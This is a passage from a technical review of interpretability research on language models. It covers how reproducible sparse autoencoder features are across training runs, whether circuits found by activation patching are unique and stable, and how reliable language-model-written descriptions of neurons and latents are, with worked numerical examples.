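Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. With about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE was more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In the second and third rows, reconstruction quality is almost the same and the ReLU SAE is still more stable, but it needs nearly three times as many active latents.

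Dead latents, which never activate, probably explain much more of the conflict. They get no training signal from reconstruction, so their directions stay close to their random starting values and match nothing in another run. Song and colleagues report that their standard ReLU SAEs had more dead latents than their TopK SAEs, and PW-MCC includes them all. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead latents. Only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser ReLU SAE were unstable by their measure, and a dead latent almost always would be. Few of that SAE's latents can therefore have been dead, so the two studies scored very different ReLU SAEs.

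Dead latents may not explain the whole gap. If live latents had an average similarity of 0.85 and dead ones 0.1, half of the latents would have to be dead to produce Song and colleagues' score of 0.47, but *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found about 20% dead latents in smaller ReLU SAEs. The training recipes also differed. Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder direction, while Song and colleagues let it vary and included it in the penalty.

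Training ReLU and TopK SAEs with the same recipe and scoring them with and without dead latents could settle the question. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a suitable filter that counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. For now, the evidence suggests that ReLU SAEs are more consistent when few latents are dead, and that TopK SAEs reconstruct better.

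### Agreement that the method builds in

In 2025, Fel, Lubana and others proposed archetypal SAEs as a remedy for instability. These first group the activations into clusters and then require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. If $C$ contains the centres, the dictionary is

$$D=WC$$

where each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance away from these averages.

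Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to how they are initialised. Each latent starts at a cluster centre, and the centres are the same in every run, so all the runs begin with identical dictionaries. Fel and colleagues changed the order of the training data between runs, while Song and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights. The comparison therefore exposed ordinary SAEs, but not archetypal SAEs, to variation from different starting points.

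Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal and ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from each latent to its nearest counterpart in another run. When archetypal SAEs started from the same dictionary, the distance stayed at zero throughout training. When the runs started from different random dictionaries, the archetypal constraint made them agree less, with a distance after 50 million tokens of about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

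Cosine similarity can be misleading when activations have a large average, because all the cluster centres then point in roughly the same direction from the origin. For example, $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, $(10,0)$, leaves two opposite directions. For Pythia, the average similarity between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after centring. Any method that keeps its directions close to the average can therefore appear stable on uncentred data.

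A shared starting point lets two laboratories with the same data obtain nearly the same list of features, though their agreement is no evidence that the list is right. This approach may have a serious drawback for language models, because Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

Joint training imposes agreement more directly. In 2024, Luke Marks and others trained two SAEs in parallel, with a penalty when their features differed. According to *Aligned Training*, this doubles the compute needed for training. Agreement between the two SAEs doesn't independently confirm their features, because the penalty pushes them to agree. A fairer test would be to train a second pair separately and compare it with the first.

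### Leaving the SAE less freedom

Other methods change what an SAE can learn but let each run start from its own random weights. If these runs agree, training produced that agreement, but on the solution to a modified problem. That solution may or may not be closer to the features the network uses.

One such method, from Wang and others (2025), orders the latents by requiring the first few to give a reasonable reconstruction of the activations, the first few dozen a better one, and so on. A normal SAE only needs to reconstruct activations with all its latents available. The ordering rules out many ways of dividing up the same information. HierarchicalTopK, in the table above, uses a related idea and trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents. Compared with ordinary TopK, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while the variance explained fell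 by 1.6 percentage points.

Nested reconstruction doesn't always make features more consistent, though. Song and colleagues tested another nested design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains small dictionaries inside larger ones. Its PW-MCC was 0.63 on Pythia, compared with 0.77 for ordinary BatchTopK, and it also scored lower on Gemma.

*Aligned Training* instead links each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. In a normal SAE the two can be almost at right angles, and Brzozowski and Chung found that such latents tend to be uninterpretable. Their method keeps a free vector $r_i$ for each latent and computes the encoder direction from it and the decoder direction $e_i$:

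$$w_i=r_i+\frac{1-r_i\cdot e_i}{\|e_i\|^2}\,e_i$$

This guarantees that $w_i\cdot e_i=1$. For example, if $e_i=(1,0)$ and $r_i=(0.4,0.7)$, the encoder direction is $(1,0.7)$. In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the method almost eliminated dead latents, improved reconstruction and made the decoders from different runs more similar, without extra training compute. However, in a test of removing misleading cues from a classifier, standard training did slightly better on Gemma when few latents were active.

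Gerasimov and colleagues gave reconstruction errors more weight in directions where the activations vary little. This made latents more stable but reconstruction much worse.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same decoder directions and the same accuracy but activate different latents for the same inputs, and so explain those inputs differently. In the three-direction example, one SAE could represent $(2,2)$ as dialogue and the other as a Korean citation. Most of the scores above compare only decoder directions, so they would not detect this difference.

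Nelson and his co-authors show that both the dictionary and the latents' activations are nearly unique if the SAE reconstructs well, the data are varied enough, and latents that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions. The last condition is much easier to check than the spark condition because it covers only combinations that occur in the data. Their modified TopK SAEs reconstructed with less error and were more stable than standard ones. One change lets latents take negative values, so the SAE doesn't need separate latents for a direction and its opposite.

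### Pooling runs and changing the training text

Ensembling combines several independently trained SAEs. Gadgil and others (2025) did this with standard statistical methods, the simplest of which keeps every latent from every run. Ten SAEs with 16,384 latents each would give 163,840 latents, including many near-duplicates.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a smaller SAE from such a pool. They added a latent to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there was below 0.7. They then used the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities to initialize a new SAE and trained it for another 2 million tokens. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. On a standard benchmark, it was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) but slightly worse at removing misleading cues (0.258 against 0.269). An SAE built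 from the least reproducible latents reconstructed activations worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens.

When a latent recurs across the source SAEs, that is evidence that the data and the training method favour it, because pooling doesn't force the SAEs to agree. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs, although a modest number was enough for stable latents to dominate the selection. The method can also discard rare features that most runs miss. Some selected latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions can still be useful for reconstruction.

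Cho and others (2025) changed the training text instead. They argue that outside text may differ from the distribution a language model has learned, and report that SAEs trained on text the model generated were more consistent across seeds. The SAEs are still trained independently, so this method doesn't force them to agree either. But it changes the probe dataset, and an SAE trained this way could miss features for kinds of text that the model receives as input but rarely generates.

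### Recurring latents as evidence about the network

Independent runs can produce the same latents because of the training data or the SAE's design rather than anything the network has learned. To check for this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable across runs, although many latents still received written descriptions with high scores. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which description scores alone could not do reliably.

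In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop a theory in which language models have a unique set of basic features. They prove that, if such features exist, SAEs should recover more of them as they grow in size, starting with the most common in the training data. SAEs could then differ greatly even if each recovers some of these features.

The theory predicts that many latents in small SAEs should recur in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. The overlap for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

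The theory also predicts that broad features that split in larger SAEs will return in still larger ones. In tests on word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest at the two largest SAE sizes, and some broad features disappeared and then returned. This suggests that some of the splitting Leask and colleagues described is temporary.

These results support the theory but do not establish that the features exist. The proofs assume that different small sets of features always produce clearly different activations, which rules out features crowded into a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute instability to this kind of crowding. Both accounts could be right about different features, if the common ones are well separated and some of the rarer ones share a small subspace.

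Researchers can also check whether matched latents have the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends removing each latent of a matched pair separately, comparing the effects on the output, and reporting how many pairs pass alongside their cosine similarity. In the image model DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A pair with similar directions that fails this test would still count as reproducible by most of the measures above, even though its two latents would lead a researcher to different conclusions about what the network does.

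## Circuits said to explain a network's behaviour

Circuit analysis tries to explain how a network turns features into an output, one behaviour at a time. Even a reliable list of features would not explain this. The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and others worked out a circuit for this task by hand, and most later methods have used the task as a test case.

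GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP blocks, which process each word's position separately. Each component reads the summed outputs of the components before it, so any component may be connected to any later one. This gives 32,491 connections if an attention head's three kinds of input are counted separately. Researchers also build circuits from neurons or from SAE latents. Circuits built from SAE latents depend on the random seed because the latents do.

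### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

1. Choose a task and a metric. For IOI the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one that has the same structure but lacks the clue, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Run the network on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
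3. Run the network on the original prompt, but replace one component's activation with its stored value. This is activation patching, and the change in the metric measures the component's importance for that prompt.
4. Average over many prompts and keep the components or connections that matter most.
5. Test the circuit alone by running the original prompt with stored values everywhere outside the circuit.

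The program ACDC automates the search. It works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold.

Let $M(x)$ be the metric for the whole network on the original prompt, $M(x')$ the metric on the corrupted one, and $M_C(x)$ the metric when only the circuit $C$ responds to the original prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the standard formula

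$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{M_C(x)-M(x')}{M(x)-M(x')}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt, −0.5 on the corrupted one and 2.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3/4. The whole network scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. A circuit scores above 1 if its logit difference in favour of "Mary" is larger than the whole network's.

A high score means that the circuit is enough for the task, but other parts of the network might be enough too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore also measures completeness, which is whether removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything.

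### Faster scores from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores from two forward runs and one gradient computation. For a connection $e$ with activation $a_e$,

$$\text{score}(e)=\big(a_e(x)-a_e(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

The gradient only describes the effect of small changes, but patching can change an activation by a large amount. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the EAP score is zero too.

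A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. If the activation rises steadily from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for half the steps and 0 for the rest, so the score is $2\times0.5=1$, which is correct. If the activation rises slowly at first, as $2t^2$ where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for 71% of the steps and the score is 1.41. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's variant, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual change over that step, which gives 1 again. When they changed the sample of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more.

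### What replaces the removed parts

The test in step 5 replaces all activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones. Researchers have also used zeros, random noise and average activations as replacements. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much such choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

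Wang and others reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they replaced whole components with average activations, separately for each word position. When Miller and others replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Using corrupted activations instead of averages lowered the scores, and ignoring word positions lowered them further, in some cases to below zero.

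The percentage even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the whole network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. In the IOI data, some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute such extremes mainly to prompts where the whole network barely prefers one answer over the other, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. They consider this variation largely harmless, and it is a good reason not to judge a circuit by its worst percentage.

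The choice of replacement matters more because it partly determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true workings were known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit if its activations are replaced with zeros, which destroy the position information, but not if they are replaced with activations from a corrupted input, which preserve it. Three discovery algorithms had appeared to miss part of the true circuit because they used corrupted activations while the answer key was based on zeros. With a matching key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

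Later tests on newer models gave similar results. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits using corrupted activations, then tested them using average activations. Accuracy at completing Python documentation fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of any selected component. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

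### Two ways to build XOR

Even if everybody agrees on the replacement and the metric, there may be more than one valid explanation. For example, the logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. It can be built as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same output for every input, so only examining the inside of the network could show which one it uses.

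Sometimes it does. Take a network with two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,A+B)$ and $h_2=\max(0,A+B-1)$, and the output $h_1-2h_2$:

| $A$ | $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If activations above 0.5 count as "on", $h_1$ computes "A or B" and $h_2$ computes "A and B", as in the first construction. The second construction doesn't fit, since neither unit distinguishes $A$ alone from $B$ alone. Raising the cutoff for $h_1$ to 1.5 fails as well, because both units would then compute "A and B" and be off in the first two rows, where the outputs differ.

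With a few more units, many readings pass such checks.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria identify only one explanation. The network they trained to compute XOR had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to try every circuit.

They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. A circuit passed if it made no errors with the rest of the network deleted. An interpretation passed if it assigned each unit a logic gate that matched the unit's activations, as in the table above.

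They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that carry out its intermediate steps. The criterion here was intervention interchange accuracy (IIA). For two inputs $b$ and $s$, run the algorithm on $b$ but give one intermediate step the value it has on $s$. Make the same swap in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. For $n$ possible inputs,

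$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf 1\left[\text{algorithm}_{b\leftarrow s}=\text{network}_{b\leftarrow s}\right]$$

In the two-unit network, let $b$ be the input where $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and $s$ the input where only $B$ is 1. If the algorithm runs on $b$ but the step "A and B" takes its value from $s$, the output changes from 0 to 1. Doing the same with $h_2$ changes the network's output from 0 to 2, which counts as 1, so the algorithm and the network agree. An algorithm passed only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1.

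| What might be unique | What one XOR network contained |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits without errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| The algorithm's location | 159 perfect mappings across the two algorithms |

Going from two to five units per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and of algorithm mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

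Some of these circuits differ only trivially. A working circuit will often still work with one harmless connection added, and the count includes both versions. The error test is also fairly easy to pass, since XOR has only four basic inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many near-duplicates, though Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one circuit. The algorithm results are harder to dismiss because they passed a test on the network's internal states.

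Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A large model that performs many tasks may therefore have fewer alternative explanations than these networks did. But size alone didn't remove the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, just the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Two IOI circuits in GPT-2

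A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, but researchers can search for alternatives to a known one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 and then searched for another with a penalty on reusing the first circuit's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name 100% of the time when all other connections were set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

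Different starting values alone produced varied circuits, without the penalty. Twenty such runs gave circuits that averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy, and only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged mechanism, but their data suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. With the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Removing the first of the two circuits also leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The few shared connections evidently account for much of the accuracy, unless the other remaining connections interfere. The 4% overlap figure counts every connection equally, so it makes the circuits look more independent than they are.

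The shared core isn't always necessary either. Chen and colleagues reduced it to three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. Circuits for the whole task failed without them, but when the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half that used none of the three.

### Circuit discovery as estimation from a sample

An importance score is an average over whichever prompts the researcher happened to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it varies. The quantity of interest for a connection is its average effect over all possible prompts,

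$$\mu_e=\mathbb E_{(x,x')}\left[S(e,x,x')\right]$$

where $S$ is the effect of patching $e$ for one pair of prompts. The researcher estimates $\mu_e$ from a sample and then keeps the connections with the highest estimates.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact patching and often over 10% for EAP. Selection either keeps or discards each connection, so even errors this small can change whether the circuit includes a connection near the cutoff.

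They reran the search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using IOI, a task on verb agreement and one on choosing a later year. The main test was the bootstrap, which builds 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement. Each new dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them. They also generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. Overlap is again the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

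| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average share of outputs that differ from the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of 100 connections each have about 72 in common. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because it leaves out the verb task.

Settings could matter even more. In one Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combined the scores and what it used as the replacement turned a 28-connection circuit for the year task into a 10-connection one. The two circuits shared three connections and were about equally accurate. For IOI in the same model, every circuit's output differed from the network's on at least 69% of prompts, so disagreement among these circuits is weak evidence that good circuits are unstable.

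Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also advise researchers to justify their settings and vary how they corrupt the prompts. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts connections by how often they recur across many settings.

Some circuits already meet the proposed overlap standard. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models handle the difference between living and lifeless things, using three sets of prompts for each model. The overlaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.0.

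Using more prompts can't remove every difference, because a model may use different circuits for different wordings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts about verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. With enough data, a circuit averaged over both templates would be stable, but the model may never use that mixture on any one prompt. The high overlap for paraphrases in the table may be partly due to such averaging.

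### Whether different circuits do different things

Makou and colleagues argue that much of this variation is harmless. They studied a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" must continue a later "A B C" with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked about as well on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

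*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for IOI in GPT-2 small, after trying 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers responsible and the rough number of components. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the second most common to a few in late layers.

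Fixing the random seed, which chose the prompts, lowered the disagreement only to 73.1%, and fixing the metric lowered it to 59.4%. Comparing circuits of equal size, and asking only about the layers, lowered it to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. Size therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, but an auditor would still get a different answer about the layers in more than a quarter of cases.

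Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeed on the same prompts. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This seems to count against a common mechanism, although guessing could account for some of the disagreement. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. Circuits that guess will succeed on unrelated prompts whatever they have in common. But agreement stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes with 95% accuracy, so guessing doesn't fully explain the result. Makou and colleagues kept the discovery settings fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the settings. It seems quite possible that changing the words is mostly harmless and changing the settings is not.

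### Living with several explanations, or ruling some out

In their study of XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, a second one that does so equally well does not undermine it.

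This is a reasonable position for someone with a specific use in mind, but the explanation then has to work for that use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing a circuit of whole components damaged performance on other tasks as much as on its own. In one case, Wu, Tonin and Cevher used one prompt's circuit to try to encourage plural verbs on another prompt, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. If a circuit leaves out some information, that doesn't show the network never uses it, just as a latent missing from one SAE doesn't.

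Stricter causal criteria could rule out some explanations. Full causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including the parts it leaves out. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one condition of causal scrubbing, a demanding test of this kind, was much harder to meet than the usual test with average activations. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated, because the mapping itself can then perform the computation credited to the algorithm. Researchers therefore have to restrict the mapping in advance, and the result depends on the restriction they assume.

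Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. Researchers who use activation patching assume, for example, that the circuit covers every causal pathway and that patching does not switch on a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section stating its assumptions.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

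- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole network should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the original network's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers and passed everything. The others came from trained ones:

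| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that fails can still have value, since all four were far from being random parts of their networks. For two of the six circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove a fifth of the connections with little effect. A poor circuit can also pass if there are too few prompts to expose it, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal unless there is enough evidence against this. The tests examine one circuit at a time, so a pass doesn't rule out a different circuit that would also pass.

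## Written descriptions of neurons and features

The neurons or SAE latents in a circuit are identified only by number until somebody works out what each one responds to. One SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models for most of this work.

### How a language model describes a neuron

The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

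1. Run a large collection of text through the network and keep the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and have it predict the activation on every token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

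Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that activates on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter or count sentences.

Researchers now mostly describe SAE latents, and the cost of producing descriptions has fallen. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Newer scoring methods also use easier tasks than step 3 does. In detection, a model predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate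 the latent. On both tasks, chance performance scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

The choice of passages has changed too. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, showed the describing model the ten passages with the strongest activations, plus five others from a weighted random sample of activations.

### A description that fits every top example

Suppose a latent is active in 200 of 10,000 sentences. It responds strongly to rivers and weakly to lakes. The ten sentences that activate it most strongly all mention rivers, so the language model writes the description "mentions of rivers".

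| Sentences | Number | Latent active? | Description fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 100 | Yes, strongly | Yes |
| Lakes | 100 | Yes, weakly | No |
| Rivers, but only in company names | 25 | No | Yes |
| Everything else | 9,775 | No | No |

Precision is the share of sentences fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating sentences that fit the description:

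$$\text{precision}=\frac{100}{100+25}=0.8\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{100}{100+100}=0.5$$

The description misses half of all activations. Suppose a detection test uses five of the strongest sentences and five random ones. The description is wrong about only 125 of the 10,000 sentences, so there is a $0.9875^5\approx94\%$ chance that none of these is among the five random ones and the description gets a perfect score. Drawing the test sentences evenly from all 200 activations would expose the problem quickly, since half of them mention lakes.

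Evaluating a description of a neuron requires both precision and recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pets (dogs or cats). The description "animals" is too broad but has perfect recall, and "dogs" is too narrow but has perfect precision.

### Testing descriptions as claims

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit the description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large collection of text for anything that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description.

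Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new score, which combined precision and recall. A higher original score therefore did not indicate a better description, although all 300 original scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.

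Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. Over 30% of the descriptions in the full set contain the phrase "related to". One describes "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether question marks count. Two people could test it on the same neuron and get different precision without either making a mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made similar swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions worked about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations best matched the relevant words worked much better, so the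 model did contain more suitable neurons. But even in the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, producing most of the effect took hundreds of neurons. Part of the failure may therefore come from describing neurons one at a time, and latents might do better.

### One neuron, several meanings

The text in step 1 can determine the description. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an older language model that represents a sentence by 768 numbers in its last layer. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in different collections of text:

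| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions on Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They start with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Across four collections of sentences, the 25 neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, although any one collection would have suggested a clear meaning. Random directions in the layer looked just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

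Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within a region, so the most extreme ones in any direction tend to share a topic. Third, annotators see patterns that may not be there. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per direction and another found 0.56.

Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose, and found that it did in all four collections for 1.9% of word–neuron pairs. That share is small, but chance alone would produce such a trend in only 1.7% of pairs in a single collection and in almost none across all four.

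They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Repeating the procedure on the same dataset wouldn't help, because an analyst who used only Quora would reach the song interpretation every time.

### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

Even a description with high precision and recall may not reveal anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the average fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they replaced the trained model's input with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance.

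The descriptions for random networks aren't necessarily wrong. A random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to "river", and "the word river" describes it correctly. Random weights can also preserve structure that is already in the text. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few features, $x=Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying by any weights $W$ gives

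$$Wx=(WD)z$$

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions.

This makes a high score weak evidence of learning. If 80% of latents from a trained network and 75% of latents from a random one score highly, a high score multiplies the odds that a latent comes from the trained network by only $80/75\approx1.07$.

One defence of SAEs is that the score measures how well a description fits a latent, whether the network is trained or random. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture much more from trained models, and they found signs of this. In later layers, latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random models mostly responded to only one or a few. The gap in average scores is also larger in some settings, such as small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues' scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.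 Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

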